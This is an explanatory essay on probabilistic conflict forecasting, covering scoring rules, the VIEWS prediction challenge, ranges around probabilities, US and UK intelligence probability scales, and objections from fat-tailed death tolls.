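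The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates the Brier score over every possible threshold, and lower scores are better. For a point forecast, it equals the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, so point forecasts and full distributions can be compared on the same scale.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives the first district a 1% chance of 120 deaths. Her F(x) is 0.99 for every threshold from zero up to 120. If nobody dies she scores 120 × 0.01² = 0.012, and if 120 people die she scores 120 × 0.99² = 117.612. Her expected score is

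0.99 × 0.012 + 0.01 × 117.612 = 1.188.

A colleague who predicts no deaths with certainty scores 0 or 120, so his expected score is 0.01 × 120 = 1.2. Her correct warning of a disaster makes her expected score only 1% better than his, and she scores slightly worse than he does in every month without deaths. There is an 89% chance that a year passes without fighting and he finishes ahead. A forecaster who exaggerates a small risk can also do worse than one who ignores it. If she had put the risk at 2%, her expected score would have equalled his, and any higher figure would have made it worse.

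The logarithmic score, also called the ignorance score, considers only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

score = −log₂ p.

The penalty is 1 bit for an outcome given a 50% chance, 2 bits for one given 25%, and 6.6 bits for one given 1%. It is infinite for an outcome given no chance, which would ruin the record of any forecaster whose samples missed the actual toll. VIEWS prevents this by sorting tolls into 11 bins, from zero to "1,001 or more", and adding one imaginary sample to each. With 1,000 real samples, the worst possible score is log₂ 1,011, or about 10 bits. Under this version of the score, the forecaster who warns of the 1% risk has an expected penalty of 0.094 bits, 18% lower than her colleague's 0.114.

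But the logarithmic score doesn't measure how far a forecast was from the outcome. If 120 people die, a forecaster who expected 300 gets no credit for being closer than one who expected 5,000. Also, 1,100 deaths in a month and 50,000 both fall in the top bin, so they count as the same outcome.

The interval score evaluates a forecast range. VIEWS uses the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the toll 90% of the time. The score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the toll falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If 1,000 people die, a range of 100 to 900 scores 800 + 20 × 100 = 2,800, while a range of 0 to 1,500 scores 1,500. Narrowing the range therefore helps only if the toll doesn't fall outside it too often. In the first district, both percentiles are zero whether or not the forecaster knows about the 1% risk, so the two colleagues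 submit the same range and have the same expected score, 0.01 × 20 × 120 = 24.

The table gives the expected scores for four forecasts of the first district. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecast | CRPS | Logarithmic score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 1.200 | 0.114 | 24.0 |
| 1% chance of 120 deaths (correct) | 1.188 | 0.094 | 24.0 |
| 2% chance of 120 deaths | 1.200 | 0.099 | 24.0 |
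| Mean of 1.2, converted to a Poisson distribution | 1.794 | 1.826 | 26.4 |

Only the logarithmic score gives much credit for the warning. The converted mean comes last on all three scores, although the mean, 1.2, is the only one of the three best guesses that reflects the danger at all.

Hegre and colleagues made the CRPS their main measure because it accounts for the whole distribution and rewards forecasts that are calibrated and sharp, meaning concentrated on a few values. They added the other two measures to capture what the CRPS misses. An organisation that mainly wants early warning of new wars would have good reason to give the logarithmic score more weight than they did.

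### The VIEWS Prediction Challenge

The VIEWS team tested forecasts of full distributions in a public contest funded by the German foreign ministry. Thirteen teams entered 24 models. In June 2024, using data up to April, they submitted distributions of deaths from fighting involving a state for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Some teams forecast deaths by country, others by half-degree grid square in Africa and the Middle East, and a few did both.

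The teams also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data available by the previous October. This gave the organisers many more outcomes to score, but the teams could look up those outcomes while designing their models, so only the forecasts for 2024–25 were a true test.

VIEWS added simple benchmarks. One predicts no deaths anywhere, and another uses a Poisson distribution around the latest monthly toll. A third, called Conflictology, takes a country's last 12 monthly tolls and gives each a probability of 1 in 12. If a country had nine months without deaths and three with 10, 40 and 300 deaths, Conflictology gives each coming month a 75% chance of no deaths and about an 8% chance of each of the other three tolls.

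The table shows average scores for whole countries in 2018–2023, from Randahl and Vegelius, for the benchmarks and some of the teams' models.

| Model | CRPS | Logarithmic score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder: matches recent deaths to similar past sequences | 44.9 | 0.68 | 807 |
| Randahl and Vegelius's four-state model | 45.9 | 0.58 | 868 |
| ConflictForecast: conflict history and topics in the news | 47.5 | 0.62 | 770 |
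| Conflictology benchmark | 49.4 | 0.65 | 874 |
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 1.59 | 1,137 |
| Latest month repeated | 158.2 | 1.14 | 3,137 |
| One of Patrick Brandt's negative binomial models | 9,460,460 | 0.72 | 186,598,021 |

A different model did best on each score. Only the four-state model and ConflictForecast beat every benchmark on all three. ShapeFinder had the best CRPS but did worse than the Conflictology benchmark on the logarithmic score. Brandt's model, in the last row, shows how a single score can mislead. It usually gave a reasonable probability to the right bin, so its logarithmic score was close to ShapeFinder's. But some of its distributions must have extended to impossible death tolls, which worsened its CRPS but not its logarithmic score.

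The benchmarks provide some evidence for using distributions. Conflictology and the repeated month both use only a country's recent history, but Conflictology's CRPS was less than a third of the repeated month's. In 2023 the repeated month's CRPS averaged 679, compared with 54 for predicting no deaths, because it repeated a peak from the previous autumn throughout the year. Conflictology also used 12 months of history instead of one, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the benefit of using a distribution.

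PRIO reported that in February 2025, several months into the true test, Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and squares. For countries, the four-state model and another of Brandt's negative binomial models followed closely. The latter's high rank is surprising because its CRPS averaged 132 in 2018–2023, more than twice the score for predicting no deaths anywhere. A few months of results are evidently too few to tell whether a model ranks high through skill or luck.

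The challenge ended later that year, and PRIO's annual report, *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), points to a public leaderboard with each team's monthly and overall results. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models came first among all contributions in the final evaluation for squares. Conflictology was the organisers' benchmark rather than a contribution, so this ranking doesn't show that any team beat it.

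Their results for the earlier years also show how much the choice of score matters. Averaged over 2018–2023, their main model beat a forecast of no deaths in any square by only 3% on the CRPS, but by 7% on the interval score and 29% on the logarithmic score. Similarly, a correct warning in the first district improved the CRPS by 1% and the logarithmic score by 18%. Mittermaier and colleagues concluded from simulations with artificial forecasts that small differences in score can reflect large differences in quality when nearly every outcome is zero. When they ranked the models country by country, including only countries and years with violence, theirs clearly beat the benchmarks.

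Average scores also depend heavily on a few large wars. For a forecast of no deaths, the average CRPS equals the average toll, and nine of the ten worst monthly errors for that benchmark came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. Mittermaier and colleagues found that their own model's yearly CRPS correlated at 0.99998 with the number of deaths. A year's score therefore mostly reflects how many people died, and only models tested on the same months can be compared. Deaths have remained concentrated in a few places. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counted conflict deaths in 77 countries between August 2024 and July 2025, with 57,166 in Ukraine and 17,427 in Israel and Palestine, the next highest.

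### What the benchmark's success implies

Conflictology uses no data on elections, food prices or the news, and it needs only a few lines of code. Its lead suggests that most of what anyone can currently predict about next year's death tolls can be predicted from last year's. This fits the earlier finding that projecting recent violence forward works about as well as using many more variables. One likely reason is that recent violence already reflects many of the conditions a more elaborate model would try to measure.

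Other research supports this. A model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) that uses only data on past conflict scored within 0.02 of the full VIEWS system on a measure of how well forecasts rank places by risk, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes a more complex model, also limited to past violence, that beat the 2020 version of VIEWS at identifying where three kinds of violence would occur. More complex methods may therefore still help, even if extra variables add little. However, both studies tested forecasts of whether violence would occur, not distributions of deaths.

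The benchmark, Conflictology, assigns a country that has been at peace for 12 months a 100% chance of remaining at peace, so it cannot give the early warning for which the organisers wanted distributions. It still led because few countries go from peace to war in any given year and the CRPS gives little credit for forecasting that risk. It did less well in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, with a CRPS of 124, slightly worse than the 121 for predicting no deaths anywhere.

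The more sophisticated models also predict outbreaks poorly. In the previous VIEWS competition, which asked for changes in the number of deaths, most models scored worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* describes even advanced models as "caught by surprise" when violence spread to new areas or subsided. Mittermaier and colleagues find that their models are better at predicting where people will die than when. They cite a square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where many people died in 2018 although more than 99% of the model's samples were zeros. The model never gives violence a probability of exactly zero, but a chance below 1% would hardly have stood out from the thousands of other squares with similar figures.

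On this evidence, the way forecasts are expressed has improved more than the knowledge behind them. A distribution lets a forecaster express a 5% risk of a new war, but she still has to identify the countries where the risk is 5% rather than 0.1%. A fairer test of this ability would score models separately on countries that had been at peace and compare them with a benchmark that assigns each of those countries the historical rate of outbreaks.

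### Single numbers for 2026

VIEWS's public announcements still use single numbers. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025), a PRIO press release on a United Nations information site, lists ten countries or territories with their predicted battle deaths for the year. It calls these the model's central estimate, or "main mean", and gives no ranges or probabilities. The table shows the three highest predictions, with the deaths recorded in 2025 by the time of the forecast.

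| Place | Forecast for 2026 | Recorded in 2025 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28,300 | 59,600 |
| Palestine and Israel | 7,700 | about 14,000 |
| Sudan | 4,300 | about 7,200 |

The release explains that the VIEWS model allows for the possibility that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza end in 2026. A mean combines that possibility with continued war in one figure, so the forecasts do not necessarily imply that all three wars would become about half as deadly. If Ukraine had an even chance of 50,000 deaths in a year of continued war and 6,600 in a year with an early ceasefire, the mean would be 28,300, a toll that neither outcome would produce. An aid agency would want to prepare for one or the other. The release also notes that VIEWS forecasts tend to be too low, and that the forecast for Sudan had more than doubled within a month.

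The release's evidence of accuracy is that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Because the deadliest wars often last for years, repeating the previous year's list might have done as well, but the release doesn't include that comparison. Identifying the countries also doesn't test the predicted death tolls.

Iran was not among the ten, and the war that emptied the Strait of Hormuz began at the end of February. The omission doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Tenth-placed Burkina Faso had a mean of 1,200 deaths, so Iran's mean could have been anything from close to zero, which implies almost no chance of a war that kills 10,000 people, to about 1,200, which is compatible with a 12% chance of one. Governments would have wanted to know where in that range the VIEWS forecast for Iran fell, but they couldn't learn this from a list of the ten highest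 means. Adding each country's chance of more than 1,000 deaths, including countries then at peace, would have shown them the forecast risk for Iran and given outsiders a forecast they could score.

Outsiders know little about how governments use the forecasts they receive. PRIO's annual report names the British, German and Canadian governments as users but says that political sensitivities usually keep it from learning what they do with the figures. An exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which aims to build the forecasts into rules for releasing money before a food crisis. Such a rule could use a distribution directly, for example by paying out when the chance of more than 500 deaths in a region passes 20%. A rule based only on the mean would treat a region certain to have 100 deaths the same as one with a 2% chance of 5,000 deaths and a 98% chance of none.

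## What a range around a probability means

A range around a probability is harder to interpret than a range around a quantity such as a death toll. If a forecaster says there is a 90% chance that a war will kill between 500 and 3,000 people, anyone can later check whether the toll fell inside the range. With a range around the probability of an event, nobody can make the same check, because people only observe whether the event happened.

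Sentinel is a group whose forecasters look for early signs of global catastrophes. On 6 April 2026, five weeks into the war with Iran, it estimated a 39% chance (20% to 55%) that the United States would place more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July (Sempere, 2026). Readers could interpret the range in at least four ways.

| Reading | What "20% to 55%" would mean |
|---|---|
| Disagreement | The group's lowest forecaster said 20% and its highest said 55%. |
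| Expected movement | By some later date, new evidence will probably have moved the forecast to a figure between 20% and 55%. |
| Uncertainty about the right model | The chance is 20% if one theory of how the president makes decisions is right, and 55% if another is. |
| Refusal to choose | The evidence rules out figures below 20% and above 55% but doesn't favour any figure in between. |

Sentinel's range around a probability shows how much its forecasters disagree. Sentinel told a reader that the main figure is the geometric mean of its forecasters' estimates and that the range runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. The same newsletter also uses the more familiar kind of range. If the troops went in, Sentinel expected hostilities to end on 12 August 2026, with an 80% interval from May 2026 to June 2030. A reader could easily assume that both ranges work the same way.

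The reply doesn't specify which geometric mean Sentinel uses. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting team with links to Sentinel, takes the geometric mean of the odds, so the chances of "yes" and "no" still add up to 100%. Two forecasters at 20% and 55% would average 36% by this method, or 33% if Sentinel took the geometric mean of the probabilities instead. The published figure was 39%, so the remaining forecasters must have averaged slightly more than that.

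A range from lowest to highest depends on only two people's estimates, and it can only widen as more forecasters join. Later in April, Sentinel estimated the chance of an American civil war by 2030 with and without a change to the way states choose the president. The top of the range was 3.5% without the change and 7% with it, and Sempere traced the 7% to one forecaster, whose estimate had risen from 2.5%. A narrow range doesn't show that a forecast is reliable either, because people who have read the same reports may agree and all be wrong. Comparing the forecast with a second group's is a better check. In March, the Swift Centre's forecasters gave a median of 30% to a nearly identical question about troops with a deadline of 31 May, according to UnHerd (2026).

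### When a range makes no difference

Suppose a ceasefire has a 40% chance of collapsing within a year. A second analyst thinks the chance is either 20% or 60%, depending on whether the rebel leaders control their own fighters, and considers the two equally likely. Her overall probability is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%.

Suppose one analyst puts the chance that a ceasefire collapses at 40%, and a second puts it between 20% and 60%. Both should pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it collapses. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) conclude from this kind of example that a range of probabilities always implies a single one, whether or not the analyst states it. If nothing in the range is more plausible than the rest, the single figure is the midpoint. If the second analyst thought 60% twice as credible as 20%, the figure would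 be 47%.

They apply this only to ranges of probabilities. An analyst who thinks a country has between 10 and 50 nuclear weapons should not reduce that range to 30, because the possible arsenals differ and a government may need to prepare for each.

The argument is right about a single choice that someone has to make now. It also suggests testing whether a range matters by trying both ends. Sentinel gave oil a 40% chance of passing $200 a barrel before August if the troops went in and an 18% chance if they didn't. If the chance of troops going in is 39%, the overall chance of $200 oil is about 27%. It falls to 22% if the chance of troops is 20%, and rises to 30% if the chance of troops is 55%. An airline that would buy protection at any chance above 15% should therefore buy it whichever forecaster is right about the troops.

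### When a range matters

The two analysts' forecasts diverge when there is more than one ceasefire. Suppose the same rebel movement has signed truces in two provinces. The first analyst gives each a firm 40% chance of collapse and sees no connection between them, so the chance that both collapse is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The second analyst thinks that both truces depend on whether the leaders control their fighters. For her, the chance that both collapse is

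0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.02 + 0.18 = 20%.

If one truce then collapses, the first analyst still gives the other truce a 40% chance of collapse. The second raises her estimate to 50% (0.20 ÷ 0.40), because the collapse is evidence that the leaders have lost control.

The gap grows with the number of truces. With ten truces, both analysts expect four to collapse, but the first gives a 1.2% chance that eight or more will, and the second gives 8.4%. An organisation that keeps peacekeepers in reserve would need to know which analyst to believe.

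A range alone doesn't convey any of this, since "20% to 60%" could also come from two colleagues who disagree about one province. The second analyst would be clearer if she gave 40% for each truce and added that if one collapsed, the probability for the other would rise to 50%. Other people could also score that forecast.

### The value of waiting

A range can also matter when a government can wait for more evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts state a probability and then describe its "responsiveness", meaning how much it might change by a given date. They illustrate this with three versions of a 70% estimate that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house.

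To put a value on waiting, suppose a raid that finds him is worth 100 points, a raid that misses him is worth −150, and not raiding is worth zero. A raid is then worthwhile if the chance of finding him is above 60%. At 70%, raiding now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 points.

| Where the forecast may stand in a month | Raid now | Wait, then decide | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 25 | 25 | 0 |
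| 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) | 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 70% (one chance in two), 100% (35%) or 0% (15%) | 25 | 47.5 | 22.5 |

In the top row, no likely news would make a raid a mistake, so there is no reason to wait. In the bottom row, the government would gain a good deal from waiting, unless the delay lost it more than 22.5 points, for example because bin Laden might notice that someone was watching him. The average future forecast is 70% in every row, as it must be if the analysts are consistent.

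A forecast of how far a probability will move needs an end date. Sentinel's forecast was bound to end at 0% or 100% once July arrived, so "20% to 55%" could describe expected movement only up to an earlier date. The widest range in the table is also the most encouraging, because it reflects evidence that is expected to arrive. A forecast based on poor evidence may hardly move if nobody can collect better evidence.

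### The search for bin Laden

Friedman and Zeckhauser chose the example because of events in the spring of 2011, when American intelligence agencies suspected that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The agencies had found the compound by following a man they believed had once been his courier. The evidence was also consistent with the resident being a drug dealer, another wanted terrorist or a rich recluse.

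In March, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team hunting him said 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most others said about 80%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. Morell thought the differences came more from experience than from evidence, since everyone was looking at the same material. He had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of building a conclusion from fragments. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion".

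Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given Obama a single figure. They would have started with the plain average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, which is 69%, and then adjusted the weights. The 40% estimate deserved less weight because it came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence, and the team leader, who gave 95%, may have been too attached to his own work. Leaving out the red team gives 78%, and leaving out the team leader as well gives 70%. By their account, Obama settled on about 50/50, which gave the low estimates too much influence.

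Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, rejects that account of what Obama concluded. He points to Obama's later remark that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty" instead of giving him useful information. On this view, Obama was accepting that he had to decide without knowing, not estimating the odds. But in a television interview that WUSF (2014) replayed, Obama spoke of "a 55-45 situation", so he was at least willing to describe it in numbers. Since he ordered the raid while thinking of it that way, hearing 69% would probably not have changed his decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that the raid turned out well, but they don't take that as evidence that the discussion before it was sound.

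Their remedy has limits, some of which they discuss. Analysts may exaggerate their estimates to pull the average their way. Averaging also works only if everyone has the same evidence. If one analyst knows of secret weapons imports and puts the chance of an attack at 30%, and another knows of unannounced air force exercises and says 40%, someone who knew both should usually go higher than either, which is the reason for extremising. So a decision-maker given a range of opinions can't assume that the right answer lies within it.

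### Imprecise probability

Friedman and Zeckhauser assume that an analyst can always weigh the figures inside a range against one another. Some philosophers and statisticians disagree, arguing that the second analyst's "equally likely" was itself a precise claim and that she may have had no grounds for it. They would represent her opinion as a set of probabilities without weights, which they call imprecise probability.

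A range around a probability can be interpreted through bets. Someone who puts the probability that the troops go in at 20% to 55% would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if they do, and would sell such a ticket for 55 cents or more. Between those prices she would neither buy nor sell. Someone with a single probability has no such gap between buying and selling prices.

The best-known evidence that people think this way comes from Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black marbles, and another holds red and black marbles in an unknown mix. People will often pay extra to draw from the urn with the known mix, whether the prize is for red or for black. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this irrational, because it implies that red and black each have a chance below 50% in the unknown urn. But a person with imprecise probabilities needn't contradict herself. If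 she thinks the chance of red is between 30% and 70%, and she judges each bet by its worst case, she will value a ticket that pays a dollar on either colour at 30 cents.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that the bettor can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives her a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. She therefore has no need to pay extra for the known urn. But this works only if she is free to choose a side, and a government that fears an invasion can't choose which outcome would harm it.

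In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued more generally that probabilities should be "sharp", meaning single numbers. Suppose someone's probability for an event is 10% to 80%. She is offered two bets, one just after the other, and knows that both are coming.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Loses $10 | Wins $15 |
| Bet B | Wins $15 | Loses $10 |
| Both bets | Gains $5 | Gains $5 |

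Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of the bets, because A is favourable if the probability is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%. For each bet, the other person's range includes a probability that makes it unfavourable, so the usual rules for imprecise probabilities let her refuse A and then refuse B. She then misses the guaranteed $5 from accepting both. Elga argued that no satisfactory rule for acting on a range would prevent this.

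Defenders reply that she should judge the two bets together and plan to take at least one. Elga answered that once she has refused A, only B is left, and her opinion about B is the same as if nobody had ever offered A. It would be odd if she had to accept B in one case and not the other. The dispute continues, but the example shows that a forecaster who refuses to name a number gives up the guarantee that her separate decisions will make sense together.

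Ranges are also hard to score. In 2012 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that no ordinary proper scoring rule exists for them, meaning that no single-number score that changes smoothly with the forecast can give everyone who holds a range a reason to report exactly that range. Three simple attempts based on the Brier score, where lower is better, illustrate the difficulty.

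| Forecast and method of scoring | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 20% to 60%, scored at the midpoint | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 20% to 60%, averaging the scores of the two ends | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 20% to 60%, scored at the end nearer the outcome | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Scoring a probability range by its midpoint ignores the range's width. Averaging the scores of its two ends penalises the range, since the midpoint alone would score better whatever happens. Scoring only the end nearer the outcome rewards vagueness, because a forecaster who answered "0% to 100%" to every question would have a perfect record. The interval score for death tolls avoids these problems because the actual toll falls either inside the range or outside it. Nobody observes an event's true probability, only whether the event happened, so critics can build a record of Sentinel's 39% forecasts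 but not of its ranges.

Imprecise probability is still an honest way to show that the evidence is thin, and it may be the best anyone can offer under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. It works well if every figure in the range leads to the same decision, as with the airline. If the figures lead to different decisions, somebody has to choose, and a forecaster who has studied the question can usually do that better than the official who receives the range.

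### Words in place of numbers

Intelligence agencies mostly express probabilities in words, each of which can cover a range of numbers. Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls an American estimate of March 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and found that the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

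A similar misunderstanding arose over the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought that Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement.

Kent's solution was a table that tied five phrases to numbers. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He also wanted to reserve the word "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. This use of the word is close to what defenders of imprecise probability want, and readers would at least know to make contingency plans. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted the table as false precision, and he gave up on making it official.

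Both the United States and Britain now have official scales. The American one is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. The British one, called the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
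| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

These ranges define the words and don't describe an analyst's doubts about her estimate. An American analyst who writes "likely", which covers 55–80%, may think the chance is exactly 70%. The American and British scales also differ. Sentinel's 39% would be "unlikely" on the American scale, but on the British scale it falls into a gap between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". The British scale has gaps between all its terms, including one that contains 50%.

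According to the British guidance, expressing probabilities in words keeps readers from treating a judgement as more precise than it is, since most judgements don't rest on quantitative data. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested such worries in survey experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to the usual view, numbers made decision makers more cautious about risky action and more willing to gather information. But when people estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, which gives the worry more support.

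### Likelihood and confidence

Both governments also ask analysts to separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of the event, and confidence is how well founded that probability is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. An analyst who knows nothing about a country's next election might also say 50%, but with low confidence.

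ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" leaves readers unsure whether the likelihood or the analysts' confidence is high. B's analysts could write instead: "A is unlikely to invade by June. Our confidence is low, because we have no sources in A's general staff." In the British system, analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low according to the information, the quality of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. The British guidance adds that a rating can indicate how likely the judgement is to change, which is close to what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness. They would drop the general rating, since a president can't tell from "low confidence" whether waiting a month would help.

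Analysts often mix likelihood with confidence. A US assessment in January 2017 found that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had tried to help Donald Trump win the previous year's election. The CIA and FBI held this judgement with "high confidence" and the National Security Agency with "moderate confidence". The report included the official scale of likelihoods but used none of its terms in the main judgements, so readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or less well supported. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which predates the scale, also used confidence levels without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University.

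### What rounding costs

If analysts can't tell a 60% chance from a 70% one, they lose nothing by writing "likely" for both. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the band it fell in and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. For instance, a forecast of 62% became 67.5% under the American scale.

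They also tried coarser bands. Three bands correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, when readers treat these as probabilities. Two bands correspond to phrases such as "we assess", which convey only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much the rounding reduced accuracy on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven US bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
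| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Rounding made every group less accurate, and it hurt the best forecasters most. Friedman and colleagues conclude that analysts should add numbers to their words. But the loss from the official American scale is very small. Superforecasters had a median Brier score of 0.032, so a score 1.7% worse differs by only about 0.0005. The results are a much stronger argument against "we assess" and using confidence levels as probabilities. Even there, the percentages for superforecasters make the loss look larger than it is, because a small increase in a score close to zero is a large percentage of it.

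The study probably understates the harm of using words instead of numbers, because it assumes that every reader takes "likely" to mean 67.5%, whereas Kent's colleagues disagreed by 60 percentage points about the meaning of a phrase they had written themselves. On the other hand, nobody in the tournament used words, the average forecast looked only 76 days ahead, and the participants were volunteers.

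After controlling for overall accuracy, Friedman and colleagues found that the ability to make fine distinctions was associated with training, teamwork and practice, but not with mathematical skill or education. The average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability, or one about every nine percentage points. On that evidence, the difference between 39% and 41% is unlikely to mean much, but the difference between 39% and 50% may.

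Very small probabilities are an exception, although differences between them barely change the Brier score. On the American scale, "almost no chance" covers 1% to 5%, and the British "remote chance" goes down almost to zero. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a reader who sees "remote" can't tell whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. If the event is the theft of a nuclear weapon, a one-in-a-hundred chance would justify ten thousand times as much spending on prevention as a one-in-a-million chance.

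## Objections to giving decision-makers distributions

Critics object to giving decision-makers distributions for three reasons, each of which can make even an exact statement of uncertainty unhelpful. The forecaster may have no good grounds for her numbers, the official who receives them may need a plan that works whatever happens, or nobody may read past the headline figure.

### Whether a credible distribution exists

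In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer can measure the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but a government that wonders whether a rival will attack faces uncertainty, because nobody has records of many governments in the same position. John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, build on this distinction in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*, arguing that people who face a major decision often can't list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. They think such people do better to work out what is going on and choose a course that can survive surprises.

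One objection is that a probability deserves trust only if it comes from a long record of similar cases or a well-tested model, and neither exists for a war between major powers. On this view, a distribution of the war's death toll would be guesswork that looks like measurement, and an official who relied on it could do worse than one who admitted ignorance. Treating probabilities as degrees of belief explains what the numbers mean, but it doesn't show that anyone should act on them.

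Wright and Goodwin offer a more exact test, under which predictability is low when forecasters can't produce well-calibrated probabilities, or when nobody can check whether they have. Decision theory can use even a wide distribution if it is well calibrated. One reason for low predictability is that people can't give a sensible probability to a danger they haven't thought of. Scottish textile producers, for example, saw other Scottish firms as their main competitors when foreign firms were the more serious threat.

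Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) state the objection mathematically in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. A quantity is fat-tailed if rare, enormous values account for much of its total, as they do for deaths in wars and pandemics. Forecasters in tournaments estimate the probability that a quantity will cross a threshold, which gives little information about how much harm to expect if it does.

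Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a border war an 8% chance of killing more than 10,000 people. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, show how much tolls above a threshold K add to the expected number of deaths:

K × P(toll > K) + ∫ P(toll > x) dx, for all x above K.

The first term is 10,000 × 8% = 800, which would be the whole answer if every such war killed exactly 10,000 people. The second term adds the deaths beyond 10,000. In the fat-tailed distributions they consider, the chance of exceeding a toll x is proportional to x^−α, where α is the tail index. Doubling the toll cuts the chance by three-quarters if α is 2, but only by half if α is 1.

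| Tail index α | Average toll of wars that kill more than 10,000 | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| 1.5 | 30,000 | 2,400 |
| 1.1 | 110,000 | 8,800 |
| 1 or less | no finite average | no finite figure |

The 8% forecast is correct in every row and would have the same Brier score in each. A planner who knew only that forecast could therefore misjudge the expected harm by a factor of five or more.

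Errors in a probability can also produce much larger errors in the estimated death toll. Suppose a planner wants to prepare for the toll that a war has a 1% chance of exceeding, but her probabilities are half what they should be. She will prepare for a toll that is too low by a factor of 2^(1/α), where α is the tail index. That factor is 1.4 if α is 2 and 4 if α is 0.5. Taleb and his co-authors estimate that α is below 1 for wars and pandemics. The average toll must be finite, because a war can't kill more people than are alive, but it depends almost entirely on the few largest wars. Even if α were about 1.13, a forecaster would need a hundred trillion observations to estimate the average as reliably as she could from 30 observations of a normally distributed quantity.

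The 2020 paper criticizes full distributions nearly as harshly, calling them "often uninformative", because a distribution fitted to past cases leaves out extremes that haven't happened yet. It recommends extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the shape of the tail from the largest observations. Dutch engineers, for instance, design dykes for extreme sea levels, including some higher than any on record. But an estimate of the tail is part of a distribution, so this is an argument for better distributions. The method also works better for sea levels than for the actions of governments, which can study the defences against them and change their plans.

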